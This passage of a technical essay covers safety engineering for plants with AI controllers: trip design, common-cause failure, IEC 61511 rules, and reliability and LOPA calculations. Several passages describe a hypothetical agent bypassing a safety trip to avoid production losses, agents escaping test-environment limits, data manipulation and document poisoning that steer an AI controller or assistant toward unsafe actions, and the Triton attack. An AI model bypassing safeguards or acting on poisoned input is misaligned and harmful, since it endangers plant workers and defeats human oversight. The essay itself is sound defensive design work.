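The reactor calculation was based on the assumption that danger shows up as a rising temperature, which is false when reactant builds up. During the build-up, the tank may be at 75 °C, which is cooler than normal and seems safer, but contain enough chemical energy to cause a runaway later. Thermometers do not measure composition, and laboratory samples may take hours. The temperature trip will eventually act, but by then the temperature may be rising too fast for the trip to stop the runaway.

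Engineers can often find a measurable sign of such a state. If reactant accumulates only when the tank is too cold, a second safety function can close the feed valve whenever the tank is below, say, 80 °C. Start-up would then need its own procedure, because the tank begins cold. The extra function costs little, but somebody has to think of it. Engineers studying the hazards of the old loop had less reason to, because that loop kept the temperature near 90 °C and could not adjust the feed.

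A slow change can escape detection because the controller compensates for it. Suppose deposits build up on the cooling jacket over several months. The controller keeps the temperature at 90 °C by gradually opening the cooling-water valve from 50% to 95%. The temperature reading is correct, but hardly any spare cooling remains for the next disturbance. A more capable controller can mask the problem for longer because it has more ways to hold the temperature steady. A limit on the valve's position would reveal the loss of spare cooling. The temperature sensor can also drift. If it reads 5 °C too low, the reactor trips at a real temperature of 115 °C, and the peak in the earlier example rises from 124 °C to 129 °C.

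Markussen and colleagues point out that small deviations are hard for people to notice, and that this matters most when a plant also runs close to its limits. Companies often buy an optimiser precisely to run closer to them. They add that process measurements are not always independent evidence, since a software fault in the control system can corrupt the readings along with the commands. (Sensors that the control and safety functions share are a related problem, which belongs with the question of independence.)

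Values that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. In the reactor, a full feed rate is normal, and so is slow stirring during some stages of production, but the two together let unmixed reactant collect in one part of the tank. Separate limits on feed rate and stirrer speed would never trip, so the safety function needs a rule that covers both, such as closing the feed valve when the flow is above 60% and the stirrer turns at less than half speed. Every such rule adds sensors and logic, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 with ten measured variables.

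Conventional control loops tend to keep a plant within a few combinations of settings that operators come to know. An optimiser that adjusts all the setpoints together may move the plant to combinations that nobody has tried, perhaps for good economic reasons. The hazard study should therefore cover the whole range of settings that the optimiser is allowed to use.

Some causes of accidents are missing from the hazard study. This is often harmless, because a temperature trip works for any cause, listed or not, that raises the temperature no faster than the calculation assumed. An unlisted cause is more dangerous if it acts faster than that or affects something that no sensor measures. For example, a new supplier's raw material might contain an impurity that decomposes at 105 °C and releases gas. The temperature trip would then act too late, and only a pressure trip could help.

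No method can show that a list of causes is complete. Markussen and colleagues quote advice from the Norwegian regulator to search systematically for surprises, including facts that others in the company or industry know but the assessors do not. For a plant with an AI controller, the operators of the old system are an obvious source of such facts. They may know of combinations they have always avoided for reasons no one wrote down.

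### When a person has to notice

Where no sensor detects the danger, the plant depends on a manual trip. Markussen and colleagues say that relying on a manual trip typically requires a detailed risk analysis of the control function. The analysis has to cover the ways the function can go wrong, how a person could observe each of them without an alarm, and whether the operator could realistically act in time.

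An alarm makes the task easier, but it is only a message. The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has 22 alarms, each with a priority and a threshold. These alarms do not determine what to do, and acknowledging one neither changes the process nor resets a trip. Either an operator or the supervising language model may read them. If the model reads them, they may help it correct a fault in the plant, but they do not protect against the model's own errors.

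Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a plant may count an alarm as risk reduction only if the response is described in writing, an operator is trained to carry it out, and there is enough time to do so. Even then, the standards limit how much risk reduction the plant can claim for human action.

Suppose the reactor had no automatic trip, only an alarm at 100 °C and a shutdown button, with the same 2-minute response. At 2 °C per minute, the temperature takes 15 minutes to rise from 100 °C to 130 °C, so the operator has 13 minutes to understand the situation and press the button. At 12 °C per minute, the rise takes 2.5 minutes, which leaves the operator 30 seconds. An owner who gives the controller another valve may therefore make manual shutdown unworkable, even if the alarm, the button and the operator's training stay the same.

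An AI controller also makes the operator's job harder. It may raise no alarm in a situation that its training did not cover, because nothing in its software has failed in the ordinary sense. An operator who no longer makes the routine decisions also gradually loses track of the process. Markussen and colleagues summarise research showing that such operators tend to assume that all is well or that the system is probably right, and that their attention fades. When they do have to take over, they must first work out what state the plant is in. The more reliable the automation is, the less likely they are to intervene in a critical situation.

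Conventional automation causes these problems too. According to Markussen and colleagues, learned controllers may also change their behaviour with updates or further training, so that an operator's understanding of the system goes out of date. Language models add fluent explanations, which can make a bad plan sound convincing. An operator who reads that the model has lowered the cooling "to restore the heat balance" may be slower to object than one who only sees the valve closing.

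Markussen and colleagues see value in making the AI explain itself better, but they consider a deep understanding of the process far more useful in most cases than insight into the algorithm. This fits the operator's task, which is to recognise when the plant is dangerous, because an explanation from the system that caused the danger is not independent evidence. Markussen and colleagues also suggest comparing the AI's advice with that of a non-AI tool, where one exists. For urgent decisions, they recommend displays that show only a few essential values.

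In the longer term, Markussen and colleagues can imagine an AI-based detector that activates a safety function where only a person can do so today. Used alongside the operator, such a detector could catch some cases that they would miss. It would not satisfy the condition for protection against any controller, because nobody could show that it recognises every dangerous state.

### Judging the state and judging the command

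A trip depends on the state of the plant, regardless of the command. A command gate instead examines each command before it takes effect. This can stop a mistake earlier, but whether a command is safe usually depends on the state of the plant. For example, opening the reactor's feed valve to 80% is routine at 90 °C with the stirrer running, but dangerous when the tank is cold and full of unreacted material.

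Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested how much this matters when a language model does the checking. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for three small industrial systems: a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Both cases in a pair have the same command but different machine states, so the model should allow the command in one case and deny it in the other. For example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain (a beam that detects people) is clear, but not when something interrupts the beam. In 12 pairs, the states differ in a single value.

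Four language models judged each case from the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's current state added as well. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. A pair counted only if both answers were right, so a model that always answered "deny" scored zero.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
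| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Models score low without the state because their input is then identical for both cases of a pair. A fixed answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, and random guessing does no better on average. A model that answers "allow" with probability q is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the unsafe one, for an average of one correct answer per pair. Models solved three pairs without the state because their answers varied between repetitions. A stronger model could not overcome this limit, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

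Given only the command, neither Mistral Small nor Mistral 7B could tell safe cases from unsafe ones. The full test had 50 cases, of which 33 were unsafe. Mistral Small denied every case and got 33 right, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and got 17 right. Judged by ordinary accuracy alone, Mistral Small would look like a much better safety check because most of the cases were unsafe.

With the state included, the differences between the models reflect how well they used it. Taukoor and colleagues checked this by swapping the two states within each pair, which reverses the correct answers. Mistral Small then got 14 pairs right, Qwen 11, Mistral 7B 4 and Llama 1, close to their scores before the swap. The better models were evidently responding to the values, although the test cannot show whether they did so by reasoning or by matching patterns. Llama still denied 94% of the 50 cases even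 when given all the information.

The test is small. The researchers wrote the commands, chose the states and made up all the rules except the filling station's, which come from a real control program. The state information was complete, correct and clearly labelled, which is not guaranteed in a real plant. No command ran on a machine or in a simulator. The models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do with the same information.

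A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. This was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the correct answers, but it does show that the rules and the state together were enough to decide every case. Where engineers can write the rule down, there is little reason to ask a language model to apply it. Taukoor and colleagues recommend a final check against the rules and validated readings of the machine's state. The plant must also keep its independent interlocks and prevent any change in state between the check and the action that would make the decision wrong.

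Filters that screen text for harmful content are an even poorer substitute, because a command such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM" does not sound dangerous even when it is. The researchers tested two such filters on commands without giving them any rules or state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands the researchers had classed as harmless.

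A command gate that reads the plant's sensors avoids this mistake, but it cannot respond to conditions the sensors miss. If no instrument or rule reveals the unreacted material in the tank, the gate will allow the feed valve to open and the temperature trip will not activate. Adding the 80 °C feed cut-off would help with both problems.

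## What makes the safety function independent of the controller

The hypothetical reactor's temperature trip has its own thermometer, logic and shutdown valve, but a single fault could still disable both the trip and the AI controller. For example, if the trip's thermometer and the controller's sit in the same metal sleeve in the tank wall, one layer of deposit makes both respond too slowly. This is a common cause failure, which the IEC defines as several devices failing because of one event, without any of the failures causing another. The failures need not be simultaneous, so there may be time to find the cause before it disables the trip.

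### What control and safety may share

IEC 61511 requires a control system that does not itself meet the standard to be separate from the safety instrumented system, but only as far as the safety functions need. Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the US committee for the standard, calls this backpedalling in his clause-by-clause reading on the Kenexis podcast. The two systems may exchange data and even share devices if the owner can demonstrate that a failure of the control system will not disable a safety function. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 text, amended in 2017, as the current edition of the requirements.

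| Shared item | What one failure can do | What IEC 61511 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A low reading misleads the controller and keeps the trip from acting | No sharing if the failure would cause a demand, unless an analysis finds the overall risk acceptable |
| Logic hardware | A crash or program error stops control and trip together | Anything that can disturb the trip must meet the trip's SIL |
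| Final element | A jammed valve causes the demand and blocks the response | The same analysis as for a shared sensor |
| Power | An overvoltage damages both systems | An assessment of common causes, plus back-up power for trips that need it |
| Network | A false message bypasses or resets the trip | Allowance for credible failures of the control system's operator screens |
| Engineering tools | Someone editing the control program alters the trip | Access to non-safety programs must not be able to cause a dangerous failure |
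| Data | One wrong value misleads both systems | Exchanged data must not compromise the safety function |
| People | One misunderstanding enters both designs | An assessment of common causes between protective layers |

The entries on power, engineering tools and people follow the Bureau of Indian Standards text of the first edition. Its assessment of common causes covers the independence, diversity and physical separation of the layers. One example is whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. The current edition keeps this assessment, and Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that the assessment extends to systematic failures, such as design errors, whenever a plant counts several instrumented safeguards against the same event.

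Sensors are the most tempting component to share because each one costs money and needs a hole in the vessel. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal objects that if a failed flow sensor caused the flow to drop, nobody can expect the same sensor to start working again and detect the drop. Owners who still want to share a sensor have to justify it with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the possible failures into an overall probability.

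Sharing sensor readings is less risky when they go only from the safety system to the controller. The reactor's AI controller could read the trip's thermometer as well as its own, through a device that isolates the two circuits electrically. If the readings differ by more than, say, 3 °C, an alarm alerts the operators that one of the sensors has drifted. This advantage disappears if the controller relies mainly on the trip's thermometer.

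A loss of power trips the reactor, but an overvoltage could weld a relay's contacts together and keep current flowing to the solenoid when a trip should cut it off.

Other functions may run on the safety system's hardware if they cannot interfere with the trips. A common example is an alarm that compares a shutdown valve's commanded and actual positions. Engineers keep the alarm's wiring and program pages separate from the trip's. If a fault in the alarm could still disable a trip, the alarm must meet that trip's SIL.

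A duplicate controller is not an independent safeguard. Many control systems have a standby computer that takes over when the main one stops, and Marszal insists that this is not redundancy. The standby runs the same program, so it would repeat a wrong command, as would a second copy of a learned policy.

An owner could avoid the separation rules by building the whole control system to the safety standard. Marszal sees almost no reason to do this, because every setpoint change would then need formal approval and paperwork. The optimiser in the Darmstadt research factory, which chooses new settings every three minutes, could not work under that rule.

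### Separate, integrated and common platforms

Suppliers now sell control and safety systems that share much of their equipment. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four arrangements:

| Platform | Logic controllers | Connection | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
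| Interfaced | Separate | One simple data link | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate | Common network | Separate or shared |
| Common | Shared, sometimes with separate processors inside | Common network | Usually shared |

In 2017, the Association regarded the air gap as a legacy design. Integrated platforms were spreading, while common platforms were still rare. Integration is appealing partly because operators want to see the state of the trips on the screens they already use.

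The four platforms deal differently with design faults shared by the controller and the safety system. Two suppliers with separate design teams will probably not make the same mistake, although usually nobody has checked. A single supplier of an integrated platform has to build differences into the hardware and software, which an outside certifier then examines. This examination is arguably better evidence, but it covers only the product as it leaves the factory, and the same engineer may configure both halves on site. The Association therefore recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures for control and safety, even where the equipment comes in one package.

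According to the Association, separation also lets a plant change its control programs without re-examining the trips. This benefits an owner who retrains an AI controller every month more than one whose control loops have run unchanged for ten years. On a common platform, control and safety code may run on the same processor, so each update could change how the trip works.

An AI controller often runs on its own server, which makes it easy to house the control and safety logic in separate cabinets. The network and the engineering workstation then become the weak points. According to the Association, cybersecurity risk rises with the degree of integration, and a workstation that serves both systems makes it hard to keep them in separate security zones. An interfaced design suits an AI controller well because the controller can receive notice of a trip over a link that carries little other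 data.

### The probability that both fail

If the controller and the trip failed independently, the probability that both fail in the same situation would be the product of their separate probabilities. In Rushby, in *Architecture Arguments and Confidence*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives the correct formula, which comes from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = P_C × P_S + Cov(θ_C, θ_S)

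P_C and P_S are the average failure probabilities of the controller and the safety function. θ_C and θ_S are their failure probabilities in one particular situation. Cov is the covariance of θ_C and θ_S, which measures whether they tend to be high in the same situations.

Suppose that 90% of the disturbances in the reactor are ordinary and 10% are hard, for instance because deposits have slowed both thermometers:

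| Disturbance | Share | Controller fails | Trip fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 5.9% | 0.59% | 0.251% |

Within each row, the failures are independent, so the last column is a simple product. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.035%, but the true figure is seven times as high. The difference of 0.216 percentage points is the covariance, which arises because the situations that defeat the controller also tend to defeat the trip.

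If the trip instead failed with the same probability of 0.59% in every situation, the covariance would be zero, however erratic the controller was. Engineers could then multiply the failure probabilities of the controller and the trip without knowing when the controller fails. This is an argument for simple trips and for sensors that work equally well in all conditions. The covariance can also be negative, if the trip is more reliable in situations where the controller is more likely to fail.

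Rushby warns that the probabilities for each situation and their covariance are hard to estimate. Experiments and theory both indicate that even channels deliberately designed to be different may not fail independently, because some situations are intrinsically harder than others.

### The beta factor

For duplicated hardware, engineers use a cruder model with one number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a device's failures that also affect its duplicate. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines this fraction as the probability that a failure occurs in all the working channels as soon as it occurs in one.

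Suppose either of two thermometers can trip the reactor. Each has a dangerous failure rate λ of 0.02 per year, and technicians find hidden failures with a proof test once a year (T = 1). The probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the sensors do not work when the plant needs them, is approximately:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

A single thermometer has a PFD of λT/2 = 0.01. Two fully independent ones would have a PFD of 0.02²/3 = 0.00013. With β = 5%, the PFD of the pair is 0.00012 + 0.0005 = 0.00062, almost five times as high. A third thermometer of the same kind would only lower it to about 0.0005, because the common-cause term stays the same. Money is better spent on lowering β, by using a different type of sensor or measuring at a different place in the tank.

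The model assumes constant failure rates, identical devices and no more than about one demand a year. The value of β is largely a matter of judgement, typically between 1% and 10%. The model suits two thermometers far better than a learned policy and a trip, which have different parts and fail in different ways. For that pair, listing the shared causes individually in a fault tree makes more sense.

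### A complex channel and a simple one

The covariance and β are both hard to obtain for software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a method that avoids this difficulty when one channel is complex and the other very simple. The complex channel, A, presumably contains faults, so its developers claim only a certain reliability. The simple channel, B, is small enough to analyse so thoroughly that it may have no design faults. An assessor then estimates the probability that B is not perfect, instead of how often it fails.

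The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault is already settled when the demand arrives. For a known failure probability of A, it therefore carries no information about whether A will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

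The result is an upper bound:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If the reactor's AI controller mishandles one disturbance in 100, and the trip logic has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail on a given disturbance is at most 1 in 10,000. If there is no trusted figure for the AI controller, the assessor can set p_A to 1, which gives a bound of 1%.

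"Perfect" here means that the logic would never fail on any demand it could meet. This does not cover a stuck valve or a dead sensor, which need their own calculation. It also requires a correct specification, because logic that always trips at 110 °C is no use if the reactor needs a limit of 100 °C. B also has to be simple, because a claim of perfection would be hard to support for a trip that relied on a neural network.

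The assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers is harder to handle. A single discovery, such as an error in the hazard study, would make the assessor more pessimistic about both channels at once. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe this dependence between beliefs as the problem that the simple product leaves open. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a third number, C, the probability that some shared error makes both channels useless:

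P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's average estimates, excluding that shared error. With C = 0.001 and the figures above, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The shared doubt accounts for almost all of the new bound, much as the second term dominates in the beta-factor model.

Littlewood and Rushby also extend the analysis to aircraft designs in which a simple monitor checks a complex system. This arrangement resembles an AI controller with a trip more closely than two parallel protection channels do. The extension includes cases where the monitor acts when it should not, which in a plant would be a spurious trip.

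### Dependences that AI can add

Plants can increase C without any shared hardware, for example by replacing a safety sensor with a learned estimate. A thermometer can't show how much unreacted material the tank holds, so an owner might train a model to estimate it from the feed flow, temperature and cooling. Suppose the AI controller uses the same estimate to decide how much to feed. If the flow meter reads 10% too low, the estimate will also be too low. The controller then adds more reactant, and a trip based on the estimated amount does not act.

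Under the standard's rule on interference, the model and all its inputs would become part of the safety instrumented system and would have to meet its SIL. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design for autonomous vehicles that pairs a machine-learning layer with a simpler safety layer, likewise forbids feeding upstream machine-learning outputs into the safety layer. It makes an exception for lane detection, which may refine the assessment of how critical an obstacle is, as long as this does not weaken the safety guarantees. Each added link gives a fault another route into the safety function. If a fault gets through one link with probability f₁ and through another with probability f₂, it gets through at least one with probability f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, assuming independence.

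A plant could use a similar compromise, in which the learned estimate may trigger an additional trip but may never prevent or delay one that a real sensor has triggered. A wrong estimate then either causes an unnecessary shutdown or leaves the plant with the protection it already had. The owner should not claim any risk reduction for the learned estimate.

A shared plant model is harder to notice. Developers usually train a learned policy on a simulator, and the safety engineers may use the same simulator to work out how fast the temperature can rise. Suppose the simulator understates the heat of reaction and gives a maximum rise of 5 °C per minute when the true maximum is 11 °C per minute. With a trip limit of 110 °C and a 2-minute response, the engineers expect a peak of 110 + 5 × 2 = 120 °C. The real peak would be 132 °C, which is above the runaway temperature. The controller, trained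 on the same wrong figure, is also more likely to push the reactor into a state where the error matters.

Optimisation makes the controller more likely to encounter simulator errors than chance would. A policy trained to maximise output will favour operating conditions that look cheap to run and safe in the simulator, including those that look so only because the simulator is wrong. Testing the policy and the trip together on that simulator would not reveal the error. The safety engineers need at least one source of evidence that the controller's developers did not use, such as laboratory measurements of the heat of reaction or a cooling test on the real tank.

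AI tools that write code can also introduce the same error into both the controller and the safety system. If a language model misreads a drawing and mistakes a valve that springs open for one that springs closed, it may repeat the mistake in the control program and the trip logic, then approve both when asked to review them. Using two different models would reduce this risk by an unknown amount, because an ambiguous drawing is hard for both to read. Rushby's point about intrinsically difficult situations therefore applies to the plant's design as well as its operation.

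The 61508 Association's advice to use separate teams should therefore also apply to tools. A person who has not seen the generated code can write the tests for the trip from the safety specification. Trip logic, like a priority module, is usually small enough to test exhaustively.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists what an AI system relies on, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. A compromise of any of these can affect organisations that otherwise have nothing in common. Within a single plant, the failure caused by a bad controller update stays confined to the control system as long as the safety system does not take updates through the same channel.

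### When someone can change the trip

The calculations so far assume that failures are accidental and that the trip's design is settled before the controller fails. An intruder who can write to both systems breaks these assumptions by disabling the trip first and then driving the temperature up. The probability that both systems fail is then close to the probability that the intruder gets in, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities would be meaningless.

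This came close to happening in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Intruders reached the engineering workstation of the safety instrumented system and placed malicious software on its Schneider Electric controllers. The security company FireEye published an account that December and named the software Triton. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and went to their safe state, which shut down the process and led the owner to investigate. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. It said the software was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

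Triton can be read as a success for fail-safe design, because the controllers' own checks shut down the plant. The shutdown was also partly luck, since the intruders evidently did not intend it, and a more careful attack might have stayed hidden until the safety system was needed. The attack showed that outsiders can reach a safety system in a working plant. The current edition of IEC 61511 had already added a security risk assessment, and *IEC 62443 Flows into IEC 61511*, a conference paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, stresses that this assessment is mandatory.

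An AI controller gives attackers another route because it needs permission to act on the control system. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes how someone could carry out an attack by manipulating the controller's data or objectives. The controller might then shift setpoints in small, individually plausible steps that gradually use up the safety margin. A well-separated trip still works against this, but Koelemij concludes that AI systems must have no permission to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or to bypass a safeguard.

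Even without an attacker, an autonomous software agent tasked with avoiding production losses might find that a bypass command disables a trip that would halt production, and issue the command if its permissions allow. AI agents have found unintended ways around the limits of their test environments, including in 2026. A plant should therefore not rely on an agent's instructions, or on the supposed limits of its software environment, to keep the agent away from the safety system.

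The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued in December 2025. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), and prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in.

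Even an AI tool with no write access can affect the trip by influencing the people who can change its settings. In a hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker corrupts a document that an electricity grid's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it, which may alter the grid's protection settings. Restricting the assistant's permissions would not have prevented this, but requiring a second person to approve every change to the settings might have.

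### Keeping the controller out

The strongest technical barrier is a one-way connection, such as a data diode. This is an optical fibre with a light source on the safety system's side and only a receiver on the AI controller's side. The controller can read temperatures and trip states, but no software on its side can send anything back over the fibre because there is no transmitter there.

As Marszal explains in a Kenexis episode on operator screens, plants routinely want to send bypass and reset commands from the control system to the safety system. Most plants send them from the control system's ordinary screens, so a fault there could accidentally bypass a trip. An AI agent that can operate those screens could also bypass one. The current edition requires designers to account for credible failures in the screens, but the simplest solution is to move the two commands elsewhere.

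They can go to switches wired directly to the safety system or to a dedicated workstation. Marszal reports that more plants now put such a workstation in the shift supervisor's office. It requires the supervisor's password and records who did what. Operators can still see the trips on their normal screens. With this arrangement, the diode can handle everything the AI controller needs.

Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program while it is in the "run" position. Software cannot turn the key, but people can forget to return it to "run". According to Schneider Electric, the switches at the plant hit by the Triton malware were in the position that allows programming. The key should be kept in a locked cabinet, and an alarm should sound whenever someone turns it. If engineers use an AI coding assistant, it should run on a separate computer from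 the safety system's engineering workstation, and a person should review its output and transfer it to the workstation.

#### Bypass control

A bypass is a legitimate way to disable a trip, usually for maintenance. IEC's examples include blocking the sensor's signal, holding the output in its normal state and opening a pipe around the shutdown valve. According to IEN Europe's *The World of Functional Safety Standards*, the current rules require each bypass to be authorised, signalled, documented and kept as short as possible, with other measures to keep the plant safe in the meantime. Kenexis adds that a device should never stay in bypass indefinitely.

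The time limit matters because even a short bypass can add more to the PFD than all the hardware failures. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 that spends one week a year in bypass is unavailable for a further 7/365 = 1.9% of the time, which raises its PFD to about 0.029. An eight-hour bypass would add only 0.0009. These figures assume that demands are no more likely during the bypass than at other times, but maintenance may make them more likely, and an AI controller may not have been trained on a plant in that condition. A sensible extra measure is to return the reactor to its old temperature loop until the trip is back in service.

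Better design can make some bypasses unnecessary. A trip that stops a pump at low flow also prevents the pump from starting, because there is no flow yet. Operators used to bypass the trip by hand, and some forgot to restore it. Marszal describes logic inside the safety system that briefly ignores low flow after someone presses the start button. The logic rearms the trip once the flow is stable and stops the pump if no flow appears. An AI controller could then start the pump without needing permission to bypass the trip.

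#### Change control for retrained models

Change control means that someone assesses, approves and records a change before anyone makes it. IEC lists a requirement for it among the main additions to the current edition. Marszal says that engineers who discover a function missing from the safety system must revise and approve the specification before they change the design. The AI controller lies outside these rules as long as it remains an ordinary control function, so people might not think of retraining its model as a change that concerns safety.

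Koelemij argues that validating an AI system once is not enough, because data, operating conditions and model versions all change, and calls for change management of both models and their data sources. How retraining can shift a controller's behaviour is a separate subject, but some changes affect the trip even if the new model performs better. Four questions would catch most of them:

- Can the new version move a valve or pump that the old one could not, or move it faster? If so, the trip limit needs a new calculation.
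- Does it use a sensor, estimate or network connection that the safety system also uses? The assessment of common causes then has to cover it.
- Has it gained any route to a bypass, a reset or the safety system's engineering workstation?
- Did the developers correct the simulator before retraining?

The last question is easy to overlook because correcting a simulator sounds like an improvement. If the safety engineers used the old simulator to set the reactor's limit of 110 °C, the correction means the limit may be wrong too. They should recalculate it with the corrected simulator before the retrained controller goes into service.

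## How much risk the shutdown layer removes

A trip with the right limit and no link to the controller can still be broken when the reactor overheats. Its shutdown valve may have seized open months earlier without anyone noticing, because the valve stays open in normal operation. How often such hidden failures lead to accidents depends on how often the trip breaks, how long it stays broken and how often the plant needs it. An AI controller mainly affects the last of these.

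### Accidents when demands are rare

As in the thermometer example, λ is the number of hidden dangerous failures per year and T the time between proof tests. A failure can happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The trip is therefore out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is also the chance that a demand at a random moment finds it broken:

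PFD ≈ λT/2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same equation but restricts it to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two per test interval. Within those limits, the accident frequency H is the demand rate D times the PFD:

H ≈ D × PFD

If the hypothetical reactor's sensor, logic and valve together have one hidden failure per million hours, λ is 0.00876 per year, or about one failure in 114 years. With a yearly proof test, the PFD is 0.00438 and the risk reduction factor is 228. If the reactor overheats once in ten years, the trip fails to stop a runaway 0.1 × 0.00438 ≈ 0.00044 times a year, or once in about 2,300 years. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* puts the normal demand rate between one in 10 and one in 10,000 years, so this reactor's rate is at the high end.

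The PFD is an average. The chance that the trip is broken is close to zero just after a test and rises to 0.0088, twice the average, just before the next one.

Each SIL corresponds to a band of PFDs. For functions that face frequent demands, the standards also have a scale of dangerous failures per hour, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out:

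| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

By its PFD, the reactor's trip falls in the SIL 2 band.

### Layer of protection analysis

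Whether SIL 2 is enough depends on what else protects the tank and on how rare the owner wants the accident to be. Engineers usually work this out with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often one cause of one accident occurs, multiply that frequency by the PFD of each independent safeguard, and compare the result with a tolerable frequency. According to Markussen and colleagues, operating companies on the Norwegian shelf typically set the tolerable frequency. The regulator requires them to have one but does not prescribe the figure.

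Suppose the reactor's owner tolerates a burst tank once in 100,000 years. The tank also has a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that gives way before the tank does, and the disc fails to protect the tank in 1% of runaways.

| Step | Multiply by | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller overheats the reactor | | 0.1 |
| The trip fails | 0.00438 | 0.00044 |
| The bursting disc fails | 0.01 | 0.0000044 |
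| Tolerable frequency | | 0.00001 |

The result is a little under half the tolerable frequency. Without the trip, the frequency would be 0.001, a hundred times the tolerable level, so the trip needs a PFD of 0.01 or lower. A real analysis repeats the calculation for every other cause, such as a failed cooling pump, and adds up the results.

The least certain number in the table is the 0.1 for the controller. The standards give no method for calculating it, but they limit how low it can be. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers may not assume that a control system built outside the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Markussen and colleagues round this to more than one dangerous failure in ten years for a system without a SIL. The rule predates AI controllers and applied to the old temperature loop as well. An owner who uses 0.1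 in the analysis has chosen close to the most favourable figure the rule allows, and the rule is not evidence that a particular learned policy performs that well.

A similar cap applies when the control system serves as a safeguard. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow through the tubes drops, the control system turns the burner down to a small flame, which protects the tubes and avoids a full shutdown. Under the current edition of IEC 61511, the company may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for this function, and only if it documents the function, tests it and protects it against tampering. It should claim nothing if a failure of the same control loop caused the problem. An AI controller's ability to recover from its own mistakes therefore should not count, although its response to a failed pump might.

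The standards that Markussen and colleagues cite also limit the credit for human action to a risk reduction factor of 10. If a controller fails once every ten years and an operator catches nine in ten failures, one failure per century still goes uncaught, which is far too many if the result is an explosion.

If the owner counts on operators to respond to the 100 °C alarm, the trip needs a PFD of only 0.1, and a SIL 1 function is enough. But if a new AI controller can heat the reactor too fast for anyone to respond, the owner can no longer take credit for that response, and the same plant needs a SIL 2 trip.

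### When demands are frequent

The analysis so far assumes one demand every ten years. An AI controller that runs closer to the trip limit, or handles disturbances less well than its developers expected, could cause several demands a year, and the simple formula would then give the wrong answer.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* illustrates the error with a trip that breaks once in 25 years and is tested yearly, giving it a PFD of 0.02. At 100 demands a year, the simple formula predicts two accidents a year. The rate can't be that high, because an accident requires a broken trip, and this one breaks only once in 25 years. The first accident also reveals the fault, so a single failure doesn't keep causing accidents until the next test.

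A better formula starts from the failure instead of the demand:

1. The trip breaks λ times a year, at a random moment in the test interval. The time s left until the next test is equally likely to have any value from 0 to T.
2. An accident follows if at least one demand arrives before that test. For random demands at rate D, the probability is 1 − e^(−Ds).
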